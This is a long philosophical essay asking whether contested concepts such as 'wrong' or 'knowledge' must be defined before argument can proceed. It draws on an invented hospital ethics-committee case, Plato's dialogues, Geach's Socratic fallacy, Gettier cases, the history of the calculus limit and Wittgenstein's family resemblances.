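# Whether truth, morality and other contested concepts must be defined before an argument can proceed

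## What the question asks and what counts as a definition

"Define your terms" is one of the oldest rules of argument. It says that people should agree on what "just" or "true" means before they try to settle whether a war is just or a story is true. The rule is easy to follow for technical words, because somebody usually knows the definition. It is much harder to follow for contested concepts, which are concepts such as justice, truth or moral wrongness whose correct account competent speakers dispute. Philosophers have proposed definitions of these words since Plato, in the fourth century BC, without reaching agreement. If the rule applies to these words too, people should never have started many of their arguments about what to do.

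In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated in 1914), Socrates observes that everybody understands the same thing by "iron" or "silver", but that people disagree with one another and even with themselves about "justice" and "goodness". One natural conclusion is that justice and goodness must be defined before an argument about them can proceed, but Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that a full definition in philosophy belongs at the end of the work, if it comes at all. A mathematician can begin with a definition because it creates the concept, whereas a philosopher begins with a concept that people already have in a muddled form, analyses it gradually, and can never be certain of having finished. Kant added that jurists still had no complete definition of right. They had nonetheless been deciding cases for a very long time.

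### The hospital case

This case is invented, but the professional rules around it are real. An adult patient who is able to make their own decisions is due to have an operation on Thursday. A pre-operative test has found a second condition, and the diagnosis is certain and frightening. The doctor plans to tell the patient everything, but only after the operation. The patient has not said how much they want to know, and nobody knows yet whether the news would change their mind about having the operation. The doctor asks the hospital's ethics committee whether waiting is acceptable. The chaplain says the committee cannot judge whether waiting is wrong until it has defined "wrong", and the surgeon says that defining it would take forever.

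The American Medical Association's code of ethics calls it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient cannot make an informed decision. But truthfulness does not require doctors to say everything immediately or all at once. They may spread the news over time to suit the patient's preferences and ability to take it in. The code also advises doctors to seek help, for instance from an ethics committee, in weighing the benefits and harms of a delay, and to follow a definite plan so that the delay does not become permanent.

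*Decision making and consent*, the guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, also leaves room for delay. If the patient needs the information for a decision, the doctor should tell the patient that there is more to discuss, and should record what remains to be shared, why, and when the patient can have it. The GMC accepts withholding information altogether only in very exceptional circumstances, where the doctor believes that sharing it would cause serious harm. "Serious harm" has to be more than the patient becoming upset, refusing treatment or choosing an alternative. Neither passage defines "wrong".

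### Four kinds of definition

What the chaplain is asking for depends on what "definition" means, and people use the word for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) contrasts a chemist, who has to examine the metal to define gold, with a lexicographer, who has to examine how people use the word.

A real definition states what makes something the kind of thing it is, as when a chemist defines gold as the element whose atoms have 79 protons. A lexical definition reports how people use a word, as when a lexicographer records that English speakers use "gold" for a yellow precious metal. A real definition can be wrong about the thing, and a lexical definition about how people use the word. People can have one without the other. In 1750, a dictionary could accurately report the use of "gold", but no one could have given the real definition.

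A stipulative definition announces how a speaker is going to use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an invented one, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. There is no point in objecting that raimexes are not really rational, since the speaker has made them so by fiat. It does not follow that stipulation is free of risk. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, shows how an innocent-looking stipulation can wreck arithmetic. Introduce a new operation on fractions, ★, which adds the tops and adds the bottoms:

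(m/n) ★ (p/q) = (m + p)/(n + q)

Then 1/1 ★ 2/3 is 3/4. But 1/1 equals 2/2, and 2/2 ★ 2/3 is 4/5, so the definition implies that 3/4 equals 4/5. Swartz also warns of a more ordinary problem, which matters more for words like "freedom" or "democracy". Authors announce a special meaning and then, a few pages later, slip back into the ordinary one without noticing.

A precising definition draws a sharper boundary for a word that is already in use but vague. Swartz retells a *Time* magazine story about Iowa, which in 1973 was preparing to take legal action against anyone who released "objectionable odors". The state's air-pollution commissioners decided that an odor is objectionable if it lasts more than three hours, occurs more than once in three months, and offends 30% of at least 30 randomly selected residents. Hitchcock's *Definition*, a practical guide from 2020, treats sharpening a vague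 term as a mixture of reporting and stipulating. In Iowa, ordinary usage ruled out calling only the smell of bread objectionable, but the commissioners had to choose the three-hour limit themselves. The GMC's gloss on "serious harm" is also a precising definition.

The wording of a definition does not always show which kind it is. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) uses the example of a dictionary that defines a horse as a hoofed quadruped of the genus *Equus*. Someone who gives this definition might mean "this is how I shall use the word" or "this is how most English people use it", or might be describing the animal itself, with its legs, heart and liver in their proper arrangement. Moore cared only about the third kind. He thought that "good" could not be defined in this way because goodness is simple and has no parts to list, though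 he accepted that one could stipulate a use for the word or report the usual one.

If the chaplain wants a lexical definition of "wrong", someone can look it up in about a minute. A stipulation would be quicker still, and a precising definition might take an afternoon. Only a real definition, an account of what makes wrong acts wrong, could delay the argument indefinitely. The chaplain probably wants this kind, because it is hard to see how a dictionary entry would help the patient. Swartz quotes a newspaper columnist who complained in 2010 that a Canadian chief justice's reading of "liberty" went against the dictionary. Swartz replies that scholars write whole volumes on the limits of citizens' freedom, and that an entry of tens or hundreds of words has little to add.

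People sometimes define a word to take a side. Hitchcock's example is a person who insists that, by definition, only a man and a woman can marry each other. This person may be describing usage and also arguing for a position.

### Using a word and being able to define it

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. Hitchcock gives {0, 1, 2, …} as the extension of "number" as people use it in counting. The extension of "wrong" would contain every wrong act.

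A definition can pick out exactly the right things and still miss what people wanted from it. "The first President of the United States" applies to George Washington and nobody else, so as a definition of "George Washington" it has no actual counterexample, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it extensionally adequate. But Washington would still have been Washington if he had declined the office. A stricter standard also rules out possible counterexamples, and "Water is H₂O" meets it, on a widely held view. An even stricter standard requires a term and its definition to have the same sense. "Water is H₂O" fails that one, since "water" and "H₂O" plainly differ in sense. Two members of the committee could therefore agree on which acts in history were wrong and still give rival accounts of what wrongness is.

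People can also know a fair amount of what a word applies to without being able to define it. Swartz points out that children talk, and know what they are talking about, before they can define any of their words. Adults, too, used "red" correctly long before anyone had a prism. The dictionary entries that Swartz collects for "odor", "smell" and "scent" explain each word by the others, and would not help someone who had never smelled anything. CNRS's *Definition 1*, an entry in a French dictionary of argumentation, gives the example of a mushroom picker who can recognize a *Boletus badius* but can't explain how. Conversely, a medical student can recite the definition of jaundice and fail to spot it in the next patient.

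None of this counts against the chaplain yet. Someone can use a word reliably in easy cases and not know how to apply it in a hard one. Everyone on the committee would agree that it is wrong to operate on the patient for a bet, but their question was about a doctor who will wait until Friday to tell the truth.

### Four claims behind "define your terms"

The chaplain's demand could rest on any of four different claims:

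- The knowledge claim: nobody knows whether anything is F until they can define F.
- The meaning claim: people disagree only if they mean the same by their words, and mean the same only if they share a definition.
- The communication claim: undefined words cause misunderstandings that go unnoticed, so definitions should come first.
- The decision claim: people cannot settle what to do until they have settled what the key words mean.

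The knowledge claim applies even to a person thinking alone. Readers often find it in Plato's early dialogues, where Socrates asks people who are confident about particular cases of piety, for example, to say what piety is. A stipulated definition would not help him.

The problem behind the meaning claim arises only between two or more people, and an example from Moore shows the claim's appeal. One man says that a triangle is a circle. Another replies that it is a straight line, and offers as proof that a straight line is not a circle. If each has defined "triangle" for himself, neither can show that the other is mistaken. Moore was criticizing philosophers who define "good" as pleasure, or as what people desire, and then try to refute each other. The same problem could arise on the committee. Suppose that by "wrong" the surgeon means "harmful to the patient" and the chaplain means "contrary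 to the duty of honesty". Then the chaplain can say that waiting is wrong, the surgeon can say that it isn't, and both can be right, so their dispute is merely verbal.

The communication claim is about what tends to happen when people talk, so observation can count for or against it. Cicero gives a reason of this type in *De Officiis* (translated in 1913), a book of advice on duty for his son. He writes that a systematic treatment of any subject should begin with a definition, so that everyone may understand what the discussion is about, and he is surprised that the philosopher Panaetius failed to define duty. A clear stipulation would serve this purpose if the author stuck to it.

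The decision claim appears in a speech early in Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which a man tries to persuade a boy to favour someone who does not love him over someone who does. The man says that anyone who deliberates must know what the deliberation is about, and that people who skip this step end up disagreeing with themselves and each other. He concludes that he and the boy must agree on a definition of love before they ask whether love does good or harm. His argument combines the decision claim with something very like the communication claim. It is risky to quote as Plato's own advice, since the speaker is a schemer in a story that Socrates tells with his head covered for embarrassment. Later in the dialogue, though, Socrates checks that he did define love at the start, and seems pleased to hear that he did.

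A person can easily hold some of these claims without the rest. The committee's nurse, for example, is sure that it would be wrong to lie to the patient in answer to a direct question, and she doesn't feel that she needs a definition of "wrong" to know it, so she rejects the knowledge claim. But she accepts the communication claim, though she is worried about a different word from the chaplain's. She wants "withholding" cleared up before anyone votes, because she has noticed that the surgeon uses it only when a doctor never tells the patient, whereas the lawyer uses it for three days' silence.

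The lawyer thinks that nobody in the room can define "wrong" and that therefore nobody knows whether waiting is wrong. He still rejects the decision claim, because committees often vote on things they don't know and this one must decide by Thursday. The chaplain, by contrast, is certain that waiting is wrong, though she has no definition to back it up. But she doubts whether a committee can settle anything together while its members attach different meanings to the main word in the motion. Even the surgeon can grant the meaning claim. He agrees that colleagues with different definitions would talk past each other, but expects they would notice within five minutes.

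Moore held a mixed position of this sort. He wrote that people who have no answer to the question of how "good" is to be defined can still make true ethical judgments and lead lives as good as anyone else's, which is hard to reconcile with the decision claim. But he also thought that until people know the answer, they cannot know what the evidence for any ethical judgment is, which comes close to the knowledge claim. His own answer was that "good" cannot be defined, so he required people first to know whether a definition exists, rather than to have one.

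Someone may also ask for a definition without believing any of the four claims. The CNRS entry describes the request as a ploy for blocking an opponent. In its example, one person remarks that a candidate for a scientific honour has a lot of prestige, another asks what he calls prestige, and the conversation turns to a question that few people there wanted to discuss. The ploy would be especially effective on the hospital committee, because a member who wanted the doctor to wait would only have to keep everyone talking about "wrong" until Thursday afternoon.

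## Whether knowledge requires a definition

The lawyer on the hospital committee thinks that nobody there knows whether waiting is wrong, because nobody can define "wrong". He is relying on the knowledge claim. If he is right, the committee's members also don't know that it would be wrong to operate on somebody for a bet, since they can't define "wrong" any better in that case.

### What Socrates asks of Euthyphro

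Philosophers usually trace the claim to Plato. In his *Euthyphro* (translated in 2007), Socrates is about to face a charge of religious wrongdoing when he meets Euthyphro outside an Athenian magistrate's court. Euthyphro has come to prosecute his own father for murder. One of the family's hired men had drunkenly cut a slave's throat, so the father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to ask a religious authority what to do. The hired man died of hunger and cold before the messenger came back. Euthyphro's relatives say that it is impious for a son to prosecute his father, and that the dead man was a murderer anyway.

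Socrates asks whether Euthyphro knows what is pious so exactly that he isn't afraid of acting impiously. Euthyphro says he would be no better than other men if he didn't have such exact knowledge. Socrates therefore asks him to say what piety is.

Euthyphro first answers that piety is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer. Socrates replies that he did not ask for one or two pious things. He wants the single form that makes all pious things pious, so that he can use it as a model to judge whether an action is pious. Euthyphro then suggests that the pious is whatever the gods love. But he also believes that the gods quarrel, and Socrates asks what they could be quarrelling about. People can settle disagreements about number by counting, about size by measuring, and about weight by using scales. They become enemies when they disagree about what is just or unjust, good or bad. If the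 gods quarrel about these things too, some of them love what others hate, and the same act is both pious and impious.

Euthyphro next defines the pious as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first, so his definition fails. Cohen explains in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety* that the gods' reason for loving an act cannot be that they love it. If they have a reason, it is some other feature of the act, and a definition of piety ought to mention that feature.

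Euthyphro's formula could still be extensionally adequate, meaning that all the gods love every pious act and no others. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* says that to satisfy Socrates, an answer must name a feature that every pious thing has, that nothing else has, and that explains why pious things are pious. Having three straight sides makes a plane figure a triangle, whereas delighting geometers does not, even if triangles always delight them. Socrates is asking for what the first section called a real definition.

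Socrates doesn't get a definition. After further attempts, the two men return to the idea that piety is what is dear to the gods, and Socrates proposes that they start again. He says that Euthyphro would never have dared to prosecute his father without clear knowledge of piety, but Euthyphro replies that he has to go.

### The Socratic fallacy

In a 1966 article on this dialogue, the British philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of making two assumptions, which he called the Socratic fallacy:

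- (A) Anyone who knows that they are applying a term correctly must be able to state a general criterion for when it applies.
- (B) Examples of things that the term applies to are no use for finding out what it means.

Assumption A is the knowledge claim. In *Explorations in Ancient and Modern Philosophy Volume 2*, Burnyeat explains why Geach thought B follows from it. Suppose Euthyphro has no general criterion for piety and hopes to find one by looking at pious acts. A implies that he does not know that any of the acts on his list are pious. But a definition built on examples needs at least some that he knows to be genuine, and according to A he could know this only if he already had the criterion. His list is therefore useless to him.

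Geach rejected the claim that knowledge requires a definition. People "know heaps of things", he wrote, without being able to define the terms in which they say them. But he thought a discussion needs some initial agreement, about either examples or a criterion. If people broadly agree about which things a term "T" applies to, they can look for a criterion that fits those things. If they agree about the criterion, they can use it to check an example. If they agree about neither, they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by "T", and they make progress only by luck.

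Geach had also met the fallacy among his contemporaries. Borges (2018), in *Definição em Sócrates e a crítica de Geach*, quotes his two examples. One is a philosopher who would not accept that a proper name is a word until somebody rigorously defined "word". The other is a person who hears that machines aren't even alive, let alone able to think, and demands a definition of "alive". Borges objects that Geach never shows the principle to be false in every context, and that asking for a definition of "word" might be reasonable in a technical discussion about names. This is a fair point about restricted versions of the principle. But one counterexample is enough to refute A as a claim about all knowledge, and most people know that they are alive without being able to define "alive".

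### Four replies to Geach

Gregory Vlastos and John Beversluis, scholars of ancient philosophy, replied that the Socrates of Plato's earliest dialogues does not hold the principle. On their reading, he thinks that having a definition distinguishes experts, who can decide hard cases, from everyone else. Euthyphro's case is hard, and he claims to be an expert, so Socrates is entitled to ask him for a definition. Socrates might still allow that ordinary people know the easy cases. Vlastos and Beversluis admit that Socrates goes further in two other dialogues, the *Hippias Major* and the *Meno*, but they assign these to a later stage of Plato's thought.

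Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (2004), rejects this division because he finds that Socrates looks for definitions in the same way in both groups. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates imagines a man berating him for calling speeches beautiful, though nothing suggests that the speeches were hard cases. The man asks how Socrates can know whether any speech is beautiful when he doesn't know what the beautiful is, and whether he thinks he is better off alive than dead in that condition.

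However, scholars have collected 32 passages in which Socrates seems to claim some ethical knowledge without having definitions. Wolfsdorf dismisses 27 of them as either not about ethics or not really claims to know, and points out that the other five come from dialogues where nobody is looking for a definition. In one of the five, from the *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury that he knows it is bad to act unjustly. Wolfsdorf thinks Plato gave him such lines for dramatic purposes. They still make it harder to cite Socrates as an authority for the claim that knowledge requires a definition.

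Hugh Benson, another Plato scholar, accepts that Socrates holds the principle and defends him. Benson (2009) argues in *Socratic Method* that Socrates tests whether people's beliefs are consistent. Somebody asserts p and then agrees to q, r and s, and Socrates shows that q, r and s together imply that p is false. This shows that the four beliefs cannot all be true, but it doesn't show which of them is false. Socrates can run this test without knowing any examples of piety, because he can use whatever examples the other person believes in. By Benson's count, Socrates examines 21 people who have some claim to wisdom. He doesn't confirm that any of them is wise, and he persuades only seven that they are ignorant.

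This makes the principle compatible with what Socrates does, but it does not show that the principle is true. To argue that it is true, Benson relies on the meaning of "knowledge". Futter quotes him in *The Socratic Fallacy Undone* (2019) as endorsing the proposal that Socrates has in mind "a more robust sort of knowledge" than Geach does.

Prior (1998) develops a similar defence in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*. Plato distinguishes *episteme*, usually translated "knowledge", from *doxa*, or belief, and thinks that a person with *episteme* can always explain what they know. The explanation need not be a definition. For example, someone who knows that it is raining can say that they see the rain through the window. But piety can't be seen the way rain can, and Prior thinks that explaining why an act is pious requires an account of piety.

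On this reading, B no longer follows from A. Someone sorting things into kinds can begin with apparent examples, reasonably confident that some of them are genuine. When they find a criterion, they use it to discard the false examples, and their confidence about the rest becomes knowledge. Burnyeat gives much the same account of Socrates and his companions, who can hold a discussion because they have beliefs about examples, many of which may be true.

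I think Prior's defence succeeds, but it does nothing for the lawyer.

If "know" means "fully understand and be able to explain", he is right that nobody on the committee knows whether waiting is wrong, but nobody claimed to know it in that sense. His remark was alarming only because it seemed to mean that the members had no better reason to believe one answer than the other. The nurse may well have a true belief about the case and good reasons for it.

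Wolfsdorf accepts that Socrates can begin from beliefs, but he thinks Geach's main worry survives. Most of a scientist's samples need to be genuine, though not all. Socrates hardly uses samples. Wolfsdorf counts 25 proposed definitions in six dialogues and finds only one case in which Socrates lists several examples and asks what they have in common. More often Socrates tests a definition against a general assumption, for instance that courage is always a fine thing. The people he talks to nearly always agree with these assumptions, but Wolfsdorf finds no compelling reason in the dialogues to think them true.

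Green (2023), in *The "Socratic Fallacy" and the Priority of Controversy*, offers a narrower principle, that when people dispute whether something is F, they should give an account of F to settle the dispute. Green presents this as advice about method, not as a theory of knowledge. The principle fits Socrates' behaviour well. In the *Laches*, a dialogue about courage, Socrates calls horsemen and foot soldiers warriors without defining "warrior". He defines speed in a few lines, but spends the rest of the dialogue looking for a definition of courage and does not find one.

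Green's principle would let the committee condemn operating for a bet without defining "wrong", and ask for a definition before judging the delay. This principle is much more plausible than the knowledge claim. But a definition settles a dispute only if the parties can agree on it more easily than on the case. A surgeon who thinks waiting is acceptable will probably reject any definition of "wrong" that implies otherwise, and he may be right to do so.

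Futter's own view is that Socrates never infers ignorance from a failure to define. When Laches, a general, cannot say what courage is, Socrates concludes only that Laches has not yet put his knowledge into words. The mushroom picker in the first section was in the same position.

### Meno's paradox

Plato saw that the principle leads to trouble. In the *Meno*, a young aristocrat named Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates says he has no idea what virtue is, so he can hardly know what it is like, just as someone who had no idea who Meno was couldn't know whether he was rich or handsome. After several definitions fail, Meno turns this reasoning against him. He asks how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would know that he had found it if he happened to come across it.

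Socrates restates the problem as a dilemma: people cannot inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

Geach's objection was about examples, but Meno's applies to every way of looking for a definition, including being given the right one. If the lawyer has no knowledge of what is wrong until he has a definition of "wrong", he has nothing to check a proposed definition against. Even if he read the correct one in a book, he would have no reason to prefer it to an incorrect one. If knowledge requires a definition, and a search must start from knowledge, then no definition can ever be found.

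Socrates answers with the myth that the soul learned everything before birth, so inquiry is recollection. To demonstrate this, he draws a square with sides two feet long and asks an enslaved boy for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy says four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. After more questions, he sees that the side he needs is the diagonal of the original square.

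The demonstration does not depend on the myth. The boy began without knowledge, but he had some true beliefs and could use them to get rid of his false ones. However, his problem was one that people can settle by measuring, and somebody who starts with beliefs about piety cannot check them that way.

Later in the dialogue Socrates considers a man who has never been to Larissa, a town in Thessaly, but has a correct opinion about which road leads there. The man will guide others just as well as someone who knows the way. Socrates says that knowledge is still worth more, since a person who has worked out why an opinion is true is less likely to give it up. This matters in practical arguments, because a committee with the right opinion will give the doctor the right advice even if it lacks what Plato would call knowledge.

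### The regress of definitions

A different objection concerns the words that definitions contain. It can be set out in steps:

1. Suppose that nobody knows whether anything is F until they can define F.
2. A definition of F uses other words, say G and H. Nobody can use it to tell whether a thing is F unless they know whether the thing is G and H.
3. By step 1, they don't know that until they can define G and H, and the same goes for the words in those definitions.
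4. The series either goes on forever, comes back to a word that it has already used, or stops at words that people can apply without defining them.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series, and a circle helps only someone who already understands a word in it.
6. So either nobody knows whether anything is F, for any F, or people know how to apply some words that they cannot define.

The first possibility is very hard to believe, and if it were true, the person who demands definitions could not benefit from one. The second contradicts step 1.

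In "On the Geometrical Mind", written in the 1650s, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that the perfect method would define every term and prove every proposition. He thought this method impossible, because the first terms would need earlier ones to explain them. Geometers therefore leave words such as "space", "time" and "number" undefined. Pascal mocked attempts to define such words, including one writer's description of light as a luminary motion of luminous bodies. He advised defining what is obscure and leaving alone what everybody understands. He added that people who hear the word "time" all think of the same thing, even though they disagree about its nature.

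Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, used the regress more aggressively in chapter 11 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought that the demand for definitions had filled philosophy with empty talk. He argued that scientists should read definitions from right to left. "A puppy is a young dog" then answers the question of what to call a young dog, not what a puppy really is. A scientist could replace the short label with the long one, and the only loss would be time. Popper also denied that science gets its precision from exact terms. Geologists do not need to know how high a heap of sand must be to count as a dune. If height matters, they can talk about dunes between 4 and 30 feet high.

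Socrates may have seen part of the difficulty. Burnyeat notes that in the *Meno*, Socrates says a definition should use terms that the other person agrees they know. He is less careful in the *Theaetetus*, a later dialogue about knowledge, where he argues that someone who does not know what knowledge is doesn't understand "carpentry", because carpentry is knowledge of making things in wood. Burnyeat replies that no philosophical analysis could start if the words in a definition always needed explicit definitions themselves.

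The regress refutes the claim that knowledge requires a definition if the claim covers every word, but a defender can limit it to contested words. A chain of definitions can then stop when it reaches words that nobody disputes. The Iowa commissioners' definition of "objectionable odors" did this by ending in hours, months and a count of residents.

The restricted claim needs a reason for treating contested words differently, and the best available reason is in the *Euthyphro*. People can settle disagreements about weight with scales, but they have no such instrument for justice. Wolfsdorf suggests that Socrates wanted definitions to fill this gap. A definition can settle a disagreement only if people can apply its words without reviving the same dispute, and "what the gods love" failed this test. Definitions of "wrong" tend to rely on words such as "harm", "duty" or "consent", which are only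 sometimes easier to apply. Some philosophers doubt that certain basic words can be defined in clearer terms, as Donald Davidson did for "true".

### Failed definitions and Gettier's cases

The third objection is historical. Philosophers have had more than two thousand years to define the words Socrates asked about, and their failure to define "knowledge" is one of the best documented. Many accepted, or came close to accepting, the definition that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

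In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published a three-page article with two counterexamples. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and justified, but nearly every philosopher who read the article agreed that it was not knowledge.

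One obvious repair is to add that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, since Smith was relying on the false belief that Jones would get the job. In 1976 Alvin Goldman described a case that this condition does not seem to exclude. A man drives through a district full of barn fronts with nothing behind them, but he does not know they are fake. He happens to look at the one real barn and thinks, "that's a barn". He does not seem to reason from anything false, yet many people hesitate to say that he knows it is a barn. Philosophers have since tried many other repairs, and none has won general agreement.

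The argument against the knowledge claim then runs as follows:

1. Nobody has yet produced a definition of "knowledge" that they can show to be correct.
2. If the knowledge claim is true, nobody can tell whether anyone knows anything until they have such a definition.
3. People can sometimes tell. A teacher can tell that a pupil who guessed the answer did not know it.
4. So the knowledge claim is false.

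Somebody could publish the correct definition of knowledge next year, and the teacher would still have been right about the pupil this year. The argument does not show that no definition exists, although some philosophers have drawn that conclusion, often with Wittgenstein's remarks about the word "game" in mind.

A defender might attack the first premise. Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that the old definition could be correct, and that a sufficiently good theory may overrule people's reactions to Gettier's cases. Plato's characters sometimes defend a definition by rejecting the counterexample. Burnyeat points out that a counterexample works in a Socratic discussion only if the other person accepts it. When somebody objects that a definition of courage in the *Laches* excludes brave animals, the general Nicias denies that the animals are courageous. But if Weatherson is right, philosophers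 have been wrong about the definition for decades, and the teacher could still tell who was guessing during that time.

One can also deny the third premise and insist that the teacher cannot tell. This is consistent, but it gives up a very secure judgment for a general principle with much less support. Oddly, a person who holds the knowledge claim also cannot use Gettier's cases to show that "knowledge" still needs defining. Gettier's readers rejected the old definition because they could see, without a new one, that Smith did not know, and if the knowledge claim is true, they had no right to do this. Much of the record of failed definitions consists of people recognizing examples that the definitions got wrong.

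The lawyer could say that moral words are different, because people recognize wrong acts less reliably than they recognize guesses. He may be right about hard cases. But to deny that we know it is wrong to operate on a patient for a bet, he would need a principle more certain than that judgment, and the claim that knowledge requires a definition is not more certain.

### Kant and the mathematical limit

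Kant put definitions at the end of philosophical work, and he added in a note that philosophy would be in a bad way if nobody could use a concept before defining it. He thought incomplete definitions were common, and that people could use them well as long as they treated them as approximations. He made an exception for mathematics, but the history of the limit suggests that mathematicians, too, can sometimes use a concept before defining it.

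Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the second half of the seventeenth century. To find how fast x² is growing at a given point, one lets x increase by a small amount h and divides the growth by h:

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

One then drops the h and gets 2x. The answer is right, but the reasoning looks dishonest, because the division is illegitimate if h is zero and h can't be dropped if it isn't. The philosopher George Berkeley made this complaint in *The Analyst* in 1734, mocking the vanishing increments as "ghosts of departed quantities". Mathematicians had no good reply, but they kept using calculus. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used it to predict when Halley's comet would next pass closest to the sun, and it did so in March 1759, about a month earlier than they had predicted.

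Calculus had worked for well over a century before anybody could say exactly what a limit was. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a careful definition in words in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass taught the modern version in Berlin some decades later. In that version, a function f(x) has the limit L as x approaches a if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to it. In the example, 2x + h gets as close to 2x as anyone likes if h is small enough, and h never has to be zero.

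This supports the argument from failure as far as it went: people can know a great deal with a concept that they can't define. But someone in 1800 might have gone further and concluded that a definition would add nothing, and that would have been a mistake. In 1821 Cauchy also stated that if an infinite series of continuous functions has a sum, the sum is continuous, which means roughly that its graph has no jumps. Five years later the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed to an exception:

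sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

Every term is continuous, but the sum jumps when x reaches π. For each x near π, some number of terms is enough to get within ε of the sum, but that number grows without bound as x gets closer to π. If a single number of terms were enough for every x, the sum would be continuous. This distinction is very hard to state, let alone use in a proof, while "approaches" is undefined. In 1872 Weierstrass used the exact definitions to prove that a curve can be continuous everywhere and have no definite slope anywhere, which few mathematicians would have believed from intuition alone.

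In the 1960s Abraham Robinson found another way to justify the old calculations, by making sense of infinitely small numbers. These are much closer to what Leibniz had in mind than the earlier definition is, and they give the same answer of 2x. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result while the correct account of it was still open.

Mathematicians needed a definition far more for strange series, where their habits led them to the wrong answer, than for x². Green's principle about disputed cases fits this pattern. A definition of "wrong" would likewise have to agree with the cases people are already sure of, and would be most useful in the ones they aren't. But mathematicians could prove theorems from their definition and check one another's proofs. The hospital committee would find it harder to check whether its definition had given the right answer about waiting until Friday.

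## How people can share a meaning that none of them can define

The meaning claim has two halves: people disagree only if they mean the same thing by their words, and they mean the same thing only if they share a definition. If both were true, the members of the hospital committee could not be disagreeing about what is wrong, because none of them has a definition of "wrong". Most other people could not be disagreeing either, since hardly anybody can define the words they argue with. But the second half may be false, because speakers might share something other than a definition, and philosophers and psychologists have suggested several candidates.

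### Similarity to known cases

The most famous example is the word "game", which Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked what all games have in common, and told readers who felt sure there must be something, "don't think, but look!" Chess has a winner and a loser, but there is no winning or losing when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it. Patience involves no competition between players. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but takes none of the skill of tennis. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances because the build, eye colour and gait of people in one family overlap in the same way. He also compared a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, not because one fibre runs the whole length.

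Anyone can define "game" precisely for a special purpose, as the Iowa commissioners did for odors. Wittgenstein argued that people could use the word perfectly well before anyone did so, just as they could measure a field in paces before anybody fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. "Stand roughly there" is also a good instruction in a city square if the speaker points. He thought that people explain "game" in much the same way, by describing a few games and adding that "this and similar things" are games.

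Wittgenstein may have been wrong that games have no single feature in common. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits proposed that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball into the hole when they could carry it there. The definition covers patience and a child throwing a ball at a wall, but it doesn't obviously cover ring-a-ring-a-roses. Even if Suits was right, people had been talking to each other about games for centuries without his definition.

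A defender of the meaning claim could reply that people had the definition all along but had never put it into words. Wittgenstein rejected this reply. He wrote that if somebody else drew a sharp boundary, he could not recognize it as the one he had always had in mind, because he had not wanted to draw one. The reply also does little to help the chaplain, because if people can share a definition of "wrong" without being able to state it, the committee may already share one and can get on with the argument.

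Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested Wittgenstein's idea on six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They picked 20 members of each, from the obvious to the doubtful. The weapons ranged from guns and knives to feet, screwdrivers and words. Each of 400 psychology students listed the attributes of six items, one from each category, with a minute and a half per item, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added ones that plainly applied but that nobody had listed.

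In each of four categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members. In the other two, none did. Three of the four common attributes also applied to many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread. Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by how widely the other members shared its attributes. The scores closely matched earlier ratings of how typical each item was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two.

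When the students heard the results, they generally insisted that the members of each category had many attributes in common, even if they couldn't name one that every member had. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and the best examples do have a lot in common. This may be partly why a demand for definitions sounds so reasonable.

The experiment measured what people can list in 90 seconds, so it can't show that no definition exists. A category can also have a definition even if some of its members seem more typical than others. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd" has a definition that children learn in school. Still, the students in the 1975 study shared the meaning of "weapon" well enough to talk about weapons, and they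 gave no sign of relying on a definition.

People who share a meaning they can't define don't agree about everything the word applies to. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), asked 30 college students to judge the same 540 pairs, such as "apple, fruit", in two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

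If "wrong" works like "furniture", operating on a patient for a bet is a clear case of wrong, as a chair is of furniture, and waiting until Friday is a borderline case, like a pair of bookends. Few people believe there is a hidden truth about whether bookends are furniture, and Wittgenstein said that we don't know the boundaries of "game" because nobody has drawn any. The committee would then have to decide whether to call waiting wrong, with nothing to find out, which conflicts with how its members are arguing, as if one of them could be mistaken.

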